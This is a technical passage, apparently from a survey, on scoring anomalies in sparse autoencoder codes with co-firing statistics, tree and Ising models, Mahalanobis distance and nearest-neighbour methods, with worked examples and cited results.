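Zero co-firings is strong evidence that something keeps the two common latents from firing together, but almost no evidence of this for the two rare ones. The rare latents might be independent, or they might fire together 300 times as often as they would by chance.

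Suppose the dictionary has 6,300 common latents that each fire on one token in 100 and 10,084 rare latents that each fire on one in 10,000, all independently. This gives the usual average of 64 active latents per token, about 63 common and one rare. After a million trusted tokens, about 74 million pairs of latents, 55% of the total, have never fired together, and practically all of these pairs include a rare latent.

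A detector that counts how many of a token's 2,016 pairs are new would mostly be counting rare latents. A clean token with no rare latents has no new pairs. With one rare latent it has about 23, since each of the 63 pairs that this latent forms with a common one has a 37% chance of being new. With two rare latents it has about 47. By contrast, a strange combination of two common latents adds only 1. The Bernoulli surprisal score $R$ measures rarity better and with far less computation.

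Good–Turing gives a quick check for real dictionaries. It estimates how many new pairs the next clean token will have by dividing the number of pairs that fired together on exactly one trusted token by the number of trusted tokens. Here that is 23.9 million divided by a million, or about 24. The estimate holds even if the latents depend on each other, because the argument of removing one token at a time works for pairs as it does for single latents. It does require the tokens to be independent of each other.

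Tokens from the same document are not independent, which can make co-firing counts much less reliable. Suppose the million tokens come from 1,000 documents of equal length, and each of two latents fires on every token in 10 documents and nowhere else. Both have a rate of 0.01, so the table gives an expected 100 co-firings. But if each latent's 10 documents are chosen at random, there is a 90% chance that the two latents share no document and never co-fire. The absence of co-firings therefore means very little, even for latents this common.

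### Making the counts usable

The simplest remedy is to ignore every pair whose expected count, $E_{ij} = n\,p_i\,p_j$ for $n$ trusted tokens, is below some minimum such as 10. If latents are independent, clean tokens will then have at most 0.06 new pairs on average instead of 24. In the example, this rule discards 85% of the pairs in the dictionary, but a token with 63 common latents and one rare one keeps 1,953 of its 2,016 pairs. However, the detector then misses strange combinations that involve a rare latent. Two latents with rates of 0.0001 each would need a billion trusted tokens to reach an expected count of 10.

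A fixed cut-off treats an expected count of 9 as worthless and one of 11 as fully reliable. Shrinking the lift towards 1 is smoother. If the pair fired together $c_{ij}$ times, the shrunken lift is

$$\widetilde{\text{lift}}_{ij} = \frac{c_{ij} + a}{E_{ij} + a}$$

With $a = 1$, a pair that never fired together has a shrunken lift of 0.0099 if the expected count is 100, 0.5 if it is 1 and 0.99 if it is 0.01. The negative logarithms are 4.6, 0.7 and 0.01 nats, so such a pair gets a high score only if it was expected to fire together many times. If two latents with rates of 0.0001 happened to fire together once, shrinkage also lowers their lift from 100 to about 2.

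The shrunken lift is the posterior mean of a pair's true lift given its count, if true lifts follow a gamma distribution across pairs with mean 1 and variance $1/a$, and counts follow a Poisson distribution. One can therefore choose $a$ by measuring the variance of lifts among pairs with large expected counts. This assumes that lifts involving rare latents vary about as much, which they may not.

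Bertens and colleagues get a similar protection without an extra step because their data set includes the anomalies. Any combination that occurs in a transaction therefore has a count of at least 1, and one that occurs nowhere else scores exactly $\log E_{ij}$, which is 4.6 nats for an expected count of 100 and −4.6 nats for an expected count of 0.01. Adding the new token to a trusted set's counts before scoring it imitates this.

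Some pairs will have a low lift by chance. *New Probabilistic Interest Measures for Association Rules* (Hahsler and Hornik, 2008) studied lift on both simulated transactions with no associations between items and real purchases from a grocery store. A similar simulation for latents draws artificial codes in which each latent fires independently at its measured rate, so any low lifts are due to chance. This gives a lower limit on the false alarms, because real clean tokens also contain legitimate but rare combinations.

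Counting documents instead of tokens can help with rare latents. A latent with a rate of 0.0001 fires in about 10% of 1,000-token documents if its firings are spread evenly. Two such latents should both fire in about 9 of 1,000 documents by chance, but on only 0.01 of the million tokens in those documents. On the same assumption, latents with a rate of 0.01 fire in practically every document, so their pairs become uninformative. A detector might count both ways, but firing in the same document is a much looser combination than firing on the same token.

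At four bytes per counter, 134 million pairs take about half a gigabyte, which is manageable. Gao and colleagues' dictionary of 16 million latents has about 128 trillion pairs, so the same table would take 500 terabytes. One could instead store only the pairs that have occurred. Bertens and colleagues had the same problem on a smaller scale. When they considered every frequent pattern, the number of patterns and the running time grew rapidly as they planted more patterns in the data, so they used a compression algorithm to select a small set that describes the data well.

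Using triples instead would not help, because three latents with rates of 0.01 should fire together only once in a million tokens. Even among common latents, the absence of a triple is therefore weak evidence. There are also 730 billion triples to check.

### Why pair scores should not simply be added up

A token has 2,016 active pairs. Summing their scores, as $R$ sums surprisals, gives badly wrong results when latents come in groups.

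Suppose ten latents always fire together, on 1% of tokens, because they all respond to the same topic. The group's true surprisal is 4.6 nats, but $R$ counts it ten times, as 46. Subtracting the PMI of every pair overcorrects. The group contains 45 pairs, each with a PMI of 4.6 nats, so the result is 46 − 207 = −161 nats, which would imply a probability greater than 1.

The error can also make a token look too anomalous. If a token combines this group with another group of ten latents that never fired alongside it, all 100 pairs between the groups look suspicious. At a shrunken score of 4.6 nats each, they add up to 460 nats, although they all reflect the single fact that the two topics have not appeared together before. A mildly unusual mixture of two large groups would therefore outrank a much stranger combination of two isolated latents.

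Bertens and colleagues take the largest pair score, which avoids the repetition because it uses only one pair. The researcher can also explain an alarm by looking up the two latents in that pair. However, several independent oddities on the same token count for no more than one. Counting them all without repetition requires a model of the whole support.

### Tree models

The cheapest such model is a Chow–Liu tree, which C. K. Chow and C. N. Liu introduced in 1968. It links all 16,384 latents with 16,383 links and no loops. Each latent then depends directly on only its neighbours in the tree. If $T$ is the set of links, the surprisal of a support $s$ is

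$$-\log P(s) = \sum_{j} \log\frac{1}{P(s_j)} \;-\; \sum_{(i,j)\in T} \log\frac{P(s_i, s_j)}{P(s_i)\,P(s_j)}$$

The first sum is the coin model, and the second corrects it only for pairs of latents that the tree links. The tree connects the group of ten with nine links, each of which subtracts 4.6 nats. Together they subtract 41.4 nats from the first sum of 46, which leaves the correct 4.6.

To choose the links, one computes the mutual information of every pair, which is the average of the last logarithm over the four on/off combinations. The best tree has the largest total mutual information over its links, and standard algorithms find it quickly. Most of the computation is counting the pairs, which takes about 2 billion additions for a million tokens. The model has only 32,767 parameters, so fitting it takes much less data than fitting a model with a free parameter for each pair.

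A tree is good at detecting when a latent fires without its usual partner. Suppose two latents with rates of 0.01 are linked in the tree, and each fires with the other 90% of the time. When one fires alone, its surprisal given that the other is inactive is 6.9 nats, compared with 4.6 in the coin model. Scores based on pairs of active latents can't detect this, because the anomaly is that one latent is inactive.

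The algorithm handles the problem of the two soft drinks much worse when the items are as sparse as latents. Two latents with rates of 0.01 have a mutual information of 0.0001 nats if they never fire together and 0.056 nats if they always do. The algorithm will therefore use nearly all its links for latents that fire together and leave out most pairs that fire together less often than chance. If one of those omitted pairs fires together on a new input, the tree has no link to register it.

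### Pairwise maximum-entropy models

A pairwise maximum-entropy model gives every pair its own parameter. Among all distributions with the observed firing rates and co-firing rates, it is the one that assumes the least about everything else. Physicists know it as the Ising model. With $s_i = 1$ for an active latent and $-1$ for an inactive one, it is

$$P(s) = \frac{1}{Z}\exp\Big(\sum_{i<j} J_{ij}\,s_i s_j + \sum_i h_i s_i\Big)$$

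The fields $h_i$ adjust how often each latent fires. A coupling $J_{ij}$ is positive if, with all other latents fixed, one latent firing makes the other more likely, and negative if it makes the other less likely. If every support has nonzero probability, the coupling is zero exactly when the two latents are independent given all the others. So if latents A and C fire together only because both accompany B, the model has couplings for A–B and B–C but none for A–C, which avoids counting the same evidence twice.

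No computer can calculate the constant $Z$, which is a sum over $2^{16384}$ supports, but a detector doesn't need it because $Z$ is the same for all inputs and doesn't affect their ranking. Fitting the couplings is harder. The usual approach, pseudo-likelihood, avoids $Z$ by using all the other latents to predict whether each one fires. If the program exploits sparsity, one pass over a million tokens takes about a trillion operations, which is feasible. The main limit is data, because the model has 134 million couplings and a million tokens contain only 64 million firings. Fitting must therefore penalize non-zero couplings. The penalty sets most of them to zero and, like shrinkage, treats pairs with little evidence as unrelated.

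In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) fitted such models to SAE codes to find groups of latents that jointly represent a continuous concept, such as temperature or the days of the week. In some of these groups the latents cover different parts of the concept and so rarely fire together, which gives them negative couplings.

They compared five measures of how closely two latents are related, using nine latents, three each for colours, days and temperature. Ising couplings and a much simpler measure, how often one latent fires given that the other does, separated the three groups most cleanly. The correlation of activation values and the similarity of the latents' directions both failed to separate them. The result is encouraging for simple co-firing counts, but the test is small, and a measure that groups latents well may not be good at detecting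 anomalies.

The Ising method recovered groups for temperature, colours and political bias from a dictionary of 32,768 latents for Llama 3.1 8B, without prior information about these groups. Bhalla and colleagues nevertheless call such recovery unreliable, because latents that respond to several things confound the co-firing statistics. These latents would also make an anomaly score less reliable, since two of them can fire together for any of several reasons. A top-k SAE also violates the assumption that every support is possible, because it only produces supports of size $k$. With independent latents and $k = 64$, this lowers the lift of each pair by 1.6%, which is negligible compared with the sampling noise.

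### Tests on neural networks

As of October 2026, no one appears to have published a test of anomaly detection that scores pairs of SAE latents. The closest work on SAEs uses co-firing for other purposes. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (Duan, 2026) uses it to predict what else changes when someone steers a model by adding a latent's direction to its activations. Across four language models, statistics that included co-firing predicted these side effects better than firing rates alone. Duan measured firing at the last token of 2,048 texts. Two latents that each fire at a rate of 0.01 should fire together by chance on only about 0.2 texts on average in a set that size, so a trusted set of 2,048 texts would be far too small to reveal suspicious pairs.

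A proper test would need anomalies whose latents are individually as common as those of clean inputs, since otherwise $R$ could detect them too. One could make such anomalies artificially by taking half the active latents from one clean token and half from another. $R$ would then stay close to normal, while many of the combinations would be new. Detecting these codes would only be a first check, because a real model might never produce them.

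The closest work to a direct test is in image recognition. *Mitigating Simplicity Bias in OOD Detection through Object Co-occurrence Analysis* (Dai, Chen and Yu, 2026) divides an image's internal features among a few "slots", each of which tends to cover one object or part of an object. A classifier then assigns each slot to one of the classes it knows, so an image might have two dog slots and one cat slot. The method records every such mixture in the training images and checks whether a new image's mixture is among them. An unfamiliar object should produce odd mixtures, such as penguin and camel, because the classifier has to assign its slots to the nearest known classes.

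In an experiment with 200 classes of ImageNet, a labelled photo dataset, 54.9% of normal test images had a mixture of classes that also occurred in training. Among images from iNaturalist, a set of nature photographs very different from the training images, 67.9% had a mixture that never occurred in training. Images from a harder test set, whose categories closely resemble the known ones, had familiar mixtures more often than the iNaturalist images did. Unfamiliar mixtures therefore appear to be a better sign of very different inputs than of subtle anomalies, which are harder to catch by other means.

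Dai and colleagues use the familiarity of a mixture to choose which of three confidence formulas to apply, so an unfamiliar mixture doesn't flag an input by itself. On the full ImageNet benchmark, their method had an average AUROC 2.13 percentage points higher than OODD, a competing detector, with one image model and 0.71 points higher with another. Those gains come from the whole method, including the slots and the confidence formulas, so they don't show how much the combinations contribute. With 64 active latents, almost every combination is new, so exact matching is feasible here only because there are so few slots.

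*The "Beatrix" Resurrections* (2022) offers a second comparison, from backdoor detection. Its detector, Beatrix, uses ordinary channels of an image classifier instead of sparse latents. It multiplies the activations of every pair of channels and arranges the products in a table called a Gram matrix. It does the same with higher powers of the activations, which gives more weight to the strongest ones. Beatrix then checks whether a new input's table is an outlier among the tables of clean inputs from the class the model predicts. The diagonal of the table depends on single channels, so the score mixes unusual combinations with unusual individual activations.

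*Poisoning the Pixels* (2026) found Beatrix ineffective against backdoors in segmentation models, which assign a class to each pixel instead of one to the whole image. The paper grouped images by the class that covered the largest area and tested the detector on 100 clean and 100 poisoned samples.

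## Gaussian and nearest-neighbour density on sparse codes

Firing rates and pair counts ignore how strongly a latent fires, but a density score can take this into account. One method fits a simple distribution, usually a Gaussian (a bell curve in many dimensions), to the trusted codes and measures how far the new code lies from its centre. The other keeps the trusted codes themselves and finds the ones nearest to the new code.

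### Mahalanobis distance

Let $\mu$ be the mean of the trusted codes and $\Sigma$ their covariance matrix, which has the variance of each latent on its diagonal and the covariance of each pair elsewhere. The squared Mahalanobis distance of a code $z$ is

$$D^2(z) = (z-\mu)^\top\, \Sigma^{-1}\, (z-\mu)$$

In one dimension, $D$ is simply the number of standard deviations from the mean. In several, a deviation counts for less if trusted codes often vary in that direction. The density of a Gaussian falls as $\exp(-D^2/2)$, so ranking inputs by $D$ is the same as ranking them by how improbable the fitted Gaussian makes them. The diagonal version ignores the covariances:

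$$D^2_{\text{diag}}(z) = \sum_{j=1}^{m} \frac{(z_j-\mu_j)^2}{\sigma_j^2}$$

where $\sigma_j^2$ is the variance of latent $j$.

Denouden, Salay and colleagues (2018) ran an early test on the codes of ordinary autoencoders in *Improving Reconstruction Autoencoder Out-of-distribution Detection with Mahalanobis Distance*. They had noticed that reconstruction error misses some anomalies. An autoencoder trained only on handwritten zeros reconstructed some other digits better than it did 48% of the test zeros. The codes of such digits may still lie far from those of the zeros, so the researchers added the Mahalanobis distance to the reconstruction error.

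This raised the AUROC for the zeros from 0.979 to 0.995 with codes of 16 numbers, but lowered it from 0.848 to 0.773 with codes of 512. The same reversal occurred with training on twos. Widening the code changes both the covariance and what the autoencoder learns, so we can't tell from this experiment which change caused the reversal. Even a code of 512 numbers is narrow for an SAE.

### Problems with the full covariance

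For 16,384 latents, the covariance matrix has about 134 million free entries. The formula needs the inverse of this matrix, which exists only if the matrix has full rank. The rank is always below the number of trusted inputs, so the formula as it stands needs at least 16,385 of them. Even more inputs may not be enough, because a latent that never fired adds a row of zeros. If we record only whether latents fire, a top-k SAE never yields an invertible matrix, because the entries of every code add up to 64 and their sum therefore has no variance.

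The usual repair is a ridge term, a small number $\varepsilon$ added to every variance before inverting. *Mahalanobis-Guided Latent OOD Detection for Hybrid ES-DRL Control in Time-Varying Systems* (2026) includes one for numerical stability, but its codes have only three numbers. In a large dictionary, the ridge also determines how much weight unseen latents get. A latent that never fired has no covariance with any other, so when it fires with value $v$, it adds exactly $v^2/\varepsilon$ to the squared distance. With $v = 1$, this is 1,000 for a ridge of 0.001 and a million for a ridge of 0.000001.

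Another repair is to project the codes onto the directions in which the trusted codes vary. Johnston and colleagues did this for a related score on raw activations, because their data sets were small compared with the number of dimensions. They also tried a Mahalanobis distance along only the directions of greatest variance. But in SAE codes, a latent that never fired on trusted data has no variance there, so projection removes the latents that the novelty count relies on. Keeping only the directions of greatest variance also removes most of the latents that fired only a few times.

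Projection also makes the trusted set useless for choosing a threshold. If there are fewer trusted inputs ($n$) than latents and no trusted code is an affine combination of the others, every trusted input has the same squared distance, $(n-1)^2/n$, which is about 998 for 1,000 inputs. The Gaussian has enough dimensions to fit all the trusted codes equally well, so only held-out clean inputs can show how far a normal code lies from the mean.

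Despite these difficulties, the full distance is useful because it takes correlations into account. For example, the ten latents from the previous section always fire together, on 1% of tokens. When all ten fire, they add about 99 to the full squared distance, as a single latent would, but 990 to the diagonal squared distance. If one fires without the other nine, the full squared distance with a ridge of 0.0001 rises by about 9,000.

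The full distance is much worse at detecting latents that normally avoid each other. Suppose two latents with firing rates of 0.01 never fired together on the trusted set. If they later fire together, they add 200 to the squared distance, compared with 198 if they were independent. For the two soft drinks, with rates of one half, the same calculation gives 500 instead of 2. The covariance has the same weakness as the phi coefficient. The combination of a cooking latent and a court-judgment latent would therefore hardly affect even a perfectly estimated Mahalanobis distance.

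### Rare latents in the diagonal distance

The diagonal version needs only a mean and a variance for each latent. If a latent is either on or off and fires at rate $p$, its mean is $p$ and its variance is $p(1-p)$. When it is active, it therefore adds

$$\frac{(1-p)^2}{p(1-p)} = \frac{1-p}{p} \approx \frac{1}{p}$$

to the squared distance. When it is inactive, it adds $p/(1-p)$, which is tiny for a rare latent.

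The active latents of input A have rates of 0.02, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.005, and contribute 49 + 99 + 99 + 199 = 446 to the diagonal distance. Input B has the same rates except that its rarest latent has a rate of 0.00001, so its total is 49 + 99 + 99 + 99,999, or about 100,000. The surprisals of the two inputs were 18.4 and 24.6 nats. A single firing at a rate of 0.00001 adds more to the diagonal distance than a thousand firings at a rate of 0.01, but it adds only 2.5 times as much surprisal as one firing at 0.01.

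The gap is so large because sparse latents are far from Gaussian. When B's rare latent fires, it is 316 standard deviations above its mean. A Gaussian model would assign that a surprisal of about 50,000 nats, but the true surprisal is 11.5 nats.

Since $1/p$ is the exponential of the surprisal, the squared distance is roughly a sum of exponentials, and the largest term dominates. The logarithm of B's distance is 11.5, the same as its largest surprisal. The logarithm of A's distance is 6.1, and its largest surprisal is 5.3. The diagonal distance therefore ranks inputs much as the maximum surprisal does and has the same strengths and weaknesses.

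In the dictionary from the previous section, 6,300 latents are active at a rate of 0.01 and 10,084 at a rate of 0.0001. A clean token with 63 common latents and no rare one has a squared distance of about 6,300. Each rare latent adds another 10,000, and a clean token has one on average. The score therefore depends mostly on the number of rare latents, and it would take about 100 extra common latents to raise it as much as one rare latent does.

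With real values instead of on and off, the diagonal distance also depends on how strongly each latent fires. If $q$ is the typical size of a rare latent's value when active (its root mean square), then firing with value $v$ adds about

$$\frac{1}{p}\left(\frac{v}{q}\right)^2$$

A latent that fires at three times its usual strength counts as much as one that is nine times rarer and fires at its usual strength. But a latent that fires unusually weakly lowers the distance, even if it never fired that weakly on trusted data.

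A model better suited to sparse codes would give each latent a firing rate $p$ and a separate distribution of values for when it fires. The score is then $\log(1/p)$ plus the surprisal of the value, so unusually weak firing can raise it. But a latent with ten trusted firings provides only ten values for estimating that distribution.

### Zero variances

A latent that never fired on the trusted set has a mean and a variance of zero. If it stays inactive on a new input, the formula divides zero by zero, and if it fires, the distance is infinite. The simplest fix is to set a minimum variance for every latent.

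The floor matters as much here as $\varepsilon$ does for the surprisal score. If a programmer sets it to $10^{-8}$ just to avoid division by zero, each unseen latent adds 100 million to the squared distance, and the diagonal distance effectively becomes a novelty count. A similar effect could partly explain why the two SAE scores of Johnston and colleagues performed about equally well.

The smoothed firing rates introduced earlier give a more sensible floor. With Laplace's rule and 1,000 trusted inputs, an unseen latent has a rate of 1/1,002 and adds 1,001 to the squared distance. If B's rare latent is among the unseen ones, B's squared distance is 1,248 instead of 100,246. The smaller value is more reasonable because 1,000 inputs are too few to distinguish a rate of 0.00001 from 0.001.

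### Three scores as one sum

For on/off codes, the novelty count, the surprisal score and the diagonal distance are all sums over the active latents, apart from the small contribution of the inactive ones. They differ only in the weight that they give a latent with a certain firing rate:

| Firing rate on trusted data | Novelty count | Surprisal | Squared diagonal distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 2.3 | 9 |
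| 0.01 | 0 | 4.6 | 99 |
| 0.001 | 0 | 6.9 | 999 |
| 0.00001 | 0 | 11.5 | 99,999 |
| Never in 1,000 inputs, smoothed | 1 | 6.9 | 1,001 |
| Never in a million inputs, smoothed | 1 | 13.8 | 1,000,001 |

A single formula covers all three:

$$w_a(p) = \frac{p^{-a}-1}{a}$$

With $a = 1$, this is $(1-p)/p$, the weight in the diagonal distance. As $a$ approaches 0, it becomes $\log(1/p)$, the surprisal. As $a$ grows very large, the latents with the lowest rate outweigh all others, and if those are the unseen ones, the ranking matches that of the novelty count. With $a = 1/2$, a firing of a latent with rate 0.00001 weighs 35 times as much as a firing of one with rate 0.01.

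A low value of $a$, like the sum, suits anomalies that activate many mildly rare latents, while a high value, like the maximum, suits those that activate one or two very rare latents.

### Distance to the nearest trusted codes

A Gaussian fitted to the trusted codes has its highest density at their mean. Every latent that ever fired on the trusted data is slightly active in that mean, so no token has a code near it. Nearest-neighbour methods instead compare a new code with actual trusted codes.

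The simplest such score is the distance to the $k$-th nearest trusted point. ($k$ is now a number of neighbours, not the number of latents that a top-k SAE keeps.) Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, applied it to the ordinary features of image classifiers. They scale every vector to length one and compute

$$r_k(z) = \lVert z - z_{(k)} \rVert$$

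where $z_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th nearest trusted vector. A ball of radius $r_k$ around the new point contains $k$ trusted points, so a large radius means low density. Averaging the distances to all $k$ neighbours worked about as well.

On a classifier for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, this gave an average FPR95 of 29%, compared with 38% for a Mahalanobis detector on the same model. Sun and colleagues attribute the difference to the Mahalanobis detector's Gaussian assumption, since their features failed a standard test of normality. A latent that is zero on 99.6% of tokens is even more clearly non-Gaussian. But their features were dense 512-dimensional vectors, and distances between sparse codes behave differently.

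A plain distance also ignores differences in density between regions. If a trusted set contains thousands of nearly identical licence notices and a few dozen poems, a clean line of verse will be further from its neighbours than a strangely altered licence notice is from its own. Breunig, Kriegel and colleagues designed the local outlier factor for this problem in *LOF* (2000). The factor compares the density around a point with the density around the point's neighbours.

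The calculation has three steps. First, the reachability distance from point $a$ to point $b$ is the larger of their actual distance and the distance from $b$ to its own $k$-th neighbour, which smooths out random differences between points that are very close together. Second, the local density of $a$ is the inverse of its average reachability distance to its $k$ nearest neighbours, $N_k(a)$:

$$\text{density}(a) = \left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{b \in N_k(a)} \text{reach}(a,b)\right)^{-1}$$

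Third, the local outlier factor is the average density of the neighbours divided by the density of the point itself:

$$\text{LOF}(a) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{b \in N_k(a)} \frac{\text{density}(b)}{\text{density}(a)}$$

A point inside a cluster has an LOF of about 1, however tight or loose the cluster is. If a point is twice as far from its neighbours as they are from theirs, its LOF is about 2.

Breunig and colleagues computed the local outlier factor for players in the German football league. Hans-Jörg Butt, with seven goals, had the third-highest value. Seven goals was not unusual for the league as a whole, where the top scorer had 23, but Butt was a goalkeeper and no other goalkeeper had scored. An SAE code could likewise be ordinary in the trusted set as a whole but anomalous among the codes most like it.

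The LOF paper recommends using at least 10 neighbours and taking a point's highest LOF over a range of $k$. It also warns that duplicate points can make a density infinite. Trusted prompts for a language model often begin with the same words. The activations for a token usually depend only on that token and the ones before it, so these shared openings produce identical codes. Counting only neighbours with distinct codes prevents the infinite densities.

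LOF needs testing against the plain distance before one prefers it. On one set of image features, Sun and colleagues measured an average FPR95 of 40% for LOF and 11% for the plain distance. Johnston and colleagues used LOF on raw activations and other features but not on their SAE codes.

### Measuring the distance between two codes

Let $S$ and $T$ be the supports of two codes and $o$ the number of latents they share. If we ignore the values, there are three common ways to measure how far apart they are:

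$$\text{Hamming} = |S| + |T| - 2o$$

$$\text{Jaccard} = 1 - \frac{o}{|S|+|T|-o}$$

$$\text{cosine} = 1 - \frac{o}{\sqrt{|S|\,|T|}}$$

The Hamming distance is the number of latents that are active in one code but not the other. The Jaccard distance is the share of such latents among all those active in either code. The cosine distance is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the codes. The Jaccard formula is undefined if neither code has any active latents, in which case *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* (2026) counts them as identical.

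In a top-k SAE, both supports have 64 latents, so all three depend only on $o$ and rank neighbours in the same order. The Euclidean distance, $\sqrt{128-2o}$, also gives this order. Counting shared latents is therefore enough, and *Binary Sparse Codes* (2026) does this to find a code's nearest neighbours.

The choice of distance matters when L0, the number of active latents, varies between codes. Suppose a new code has 64 active latents. One trusted code also has 64 and shares 20 of them with the new code, while another has only 10 and shares none. The Hamming distances are 88 and 74, so the unrelated code is nearer. Under Jaccard or cosine distance, the code that shares 20 latents is nearer.

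Values complicate the Euclidean distance in a similar way. In general,

$$\lVert z-w\rVert^2 = \lVert z\rVert^2 + \lVert w\rVert^2 - 2\,z^\top w$$

If two codes share no active latent, the last term is zero, so their cosine similarity is zero and their Euclidean distance depends only on their lengths. For example, a new code of length 10 is $\sqrt{104}$, or 10.2, from an unrelated trusted code of length 2, but $\sqrt{120}$, or 11.0, from a related trusted code of length 10 with a cosine similarity of 0.4. A short, unrelated code can therefore be nearer than a related one, and an anomaly with small values will seem close to the trusted set.

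Scaling all codes to length one removes this effect. Sun and colleagues found that scaling lowered the FPR95 by 61 percentage points, because normal images had longer feature vectors than OOD images and so were far apart from each other. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026) compared the SAE codes of images with the average code of a class and got the best results overall with cosine similarity, which also ignores length. They conjecture that in a sparse code, which latents are active matters more than how large their values are.

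The price is that cosine similarity discards the overall strength of a code, which may itself be unusual. A version of the Jaccard similarity for real values, which *Integrated Feature Selection for classification and Representation Learning with Group-Lasso Siamese Networks* (2026) recommends for sparse data with many dimensions, is a compromise:

$$\frac{z^\top w}{\lVert z\rVert^2+\lVert w\rVert^2-z^\top w}$$

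If one code is twice the other, their cosine similarity is 1, but this measure gives 2/3. Both measures are zero when the codes share no active latents.

### Overlap by chance

Two random supports of 64 latents out of 16,384 share 64 × 64/16,384 = 0.25 latents on average, and 78% of such pairs share none. If trusted codes were random, a new code would therefore be equally far from most of them. Even the best match among a million would typically share only five latents. With on/off codes, its Euclidean distance from the new code would be 10.9, compared with 11.3 for a code that shares no latents.

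This is an extreme case of a familiar problem in high dimensions, where the nearest and farthest points are almost the same distance away. The on/off Jaccard distance can't fix it in a top-k SAE, since it ranks the codes in the same order. Ties are also common, because an on/off score based on the $k$-th neighbour can take at most 65 different values.

Low overlap on its own is therefore weak evidence that something is new. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares latents across two dictionaries and calls a latent novel if the tokens on which it fires have a Jaccard overlap below 0.1 with those of every latent in the reference dictionary. Random sets of tokens of the same size often passed this test too.

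Neighbour methods can only work because clean tokens tend to resemble others on the same subject. Suppose clean tokens about cooking and clean tokens from court judgments each share 40 of their 64 active latents with their nearest neighbours. A code made from half of each would share only about 20 with its neighbours from either subject. With latents treated as on or off, its distance to those neighbours would be 9.4, compared with 6.9 for a clean token, giving an LOF of about 1.35. Neighbour distances can therefore detect an unusual combination of latents without counting pairs.

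The overlap of 40 is an assumption. If clean tokens shared only five latents with their neighbours, a new code that shared none would have an LOF of 1.04. Overlap will also be low for clean tokens on a subject that the trusted set hardly covers. Unlike the plain distance, LOF allows for this if their few neighbours are also far apart.

### Common latents and rarity weights

Real firing rates are unequal, which affects which codes count as neighbours. Two independent codes share $\sum_j p_j^2$ latents on average, so common latents account for most of the overlap. If 20 latents each fire on half of all tokens and the rest split the remaining firings equally, two unrelated tokens share about 5.2 latents on average, and 5 of those are among the 20 common ones.

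Consider a new token with 10 of the 20 common latents active. Of a million unrelated trusted tokens, about 1,000 will have the same 10 active, and so share at least 10 latents with it. A trusted token on the same subject might share four informative latents and the usual five common ones, for a total of nine, and would rank behind all of those unrelated tokens. With a few dozen neighbours, the score would depend mainly on latents unrelated to the subject.

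Weighting each shared latent by its surprisal corrects this. Search engines have long given rare words more weight than common ones in the same way when comparing documents. If the four informative latents each have a rate of 0.001, the related token has a weighted overlap of 4 × 6.9 + 5 × 0.7 = 31, while a token that shares only the 10 common latents has 7.

*Explaining Predictions of Deep Neural Classifier via Activation Analysis* (2020) uses the reverse weighting. It compares images by the Hamming distance between their on/off codes and weights each position by how often it is on in images of the same class. This makes sense for finding typical training images that explain a prediction, but in anomaly detection it would give more weight to the frequently active latents that already outweigh the others.

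Surprisal weights are safer than stronger rarity weights, which bring back the problem of the diagonal distance. If one divides each latent by its standard deviation before measuring Euclidean distance, a latent active in only one of two codes adds about $1/p$ to the squared distance. The rare latent in input B would add 100,000 for every neighbour that lacks it. Only about 10 in a million trusted tokens have it, so the 50th neighbour will almost certainly lack it, and the score will reflect little besides this latent.

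### Early monitors for on/off patterns

Comparing patterns of active units is older than SAEs. *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka, 2018) describes a way to warn users when an image classifier, such as one in a self-driving car, makes a decision unlike any it made in training. For each class, the method stores the on/off patterns of neurons near the output for all correctly classified training images. The "comfort zone" of a class contains these patterns and all others within a Hamming distance of $\gamma$ from at least one of them. A new image triggers a warning if its pattern is outside the comfort zone of its predicted class.

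On handwritten digits, a monitor that used 40 neurons and required an exact match flagged 7.7% of validation images, and the classifier was wrong on 11% of those. Allowing small differences, with $\gamma = 2$, made the warnings rarer and more informative. The monitor then flagged only 0.6% of the images, and the classifier was wrong on 32% of those. The classifier's error rate on all images was 1.2%.

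The data structure they used to store the patterns can handle only about 200 neurons in practice, so they monitored only some of the neurons in larger layers. The review *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023) describes later work that dropped this structure and computed Hamming distances by comparing patterns bit by bit. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) still uses this approach, grouping training data by the Hamming distance between activation patterns.

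A comfort zone for SAE codes would need to be far wider. If a clean token shares 40 of its 64 active latents with its nearest trusted neighbour, their Hamming distance is already 48.

### Storage and query costs

The table assumes the example dictionary, a million trusted tokens and four bytes per number. For the neighbour methods, it also assumes equal firing rates and two bytes to identify each active latent.

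| Method | Storage | Work per new token |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty count | 2 kilobytes | 64 look-ups |
| Surprisal | 66 kilobytes | 64 look-ups |
| Diagonal Mahalanobis | 131 kilobytes | 64 look-ups of mean and variance |
| Full Mahalanobis | 0.5 gigabytes | about 2,100 look-ups |
| Nearest neighbours, with values | 0.4 gigabytes | about 250,000 steps |
| LOF, with values | 0.4 gigabytes | about 250,000 steps |

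Because the codes are sparse, the full Mahalanobis distance is quick to compute for a new token. The calculation uses only the entries of the inverse covariance matrix for pairs of active latents, plus one precomputed number per latent. Inverting the covariance matrix takes several trillion operations, but it only has to be done once.

For the neighbour methods, one can store, for each latent, a list of the trusted tokens on which it fired. A new token then requires a search through the lists for its 64 active latents, with about 3,900 entries each. Trusted tokens that appear on none of these lists share no active latent with the new token and can be skipped. Common latents make the search much longer. If 10 of the active latents fire on half of all tokens, their lists alone contain five million entries. LOF also needs the neighbours of every trusted token in advance, and finding them takes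 about 250 billion steps even with equal firing rates.

Reducing the trusted set saves time and storage. When Sun and colleagues kept a random 1% of the ImageNet training images and reduced $k$ from 1,000 to 10, the average FPR95 rose only from 38.5% to 39.2%. Detection may suffer more with sparse codes, because a latent that activates on one token in 100,000 has a 90% chance of being absent from a sample of 10,000 tokens. A clean token that activates it would then have no neighbour that shares that latent.

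## Measured firing and co-firing in real dictionaries

The worked examples so far used invented firing rates, and most assumed that latents fire independently. Researchers have measured firing and co-firing in real dictionaries, though nearly always for purposes other than anomaly detection.

### Firing rates and dead latents

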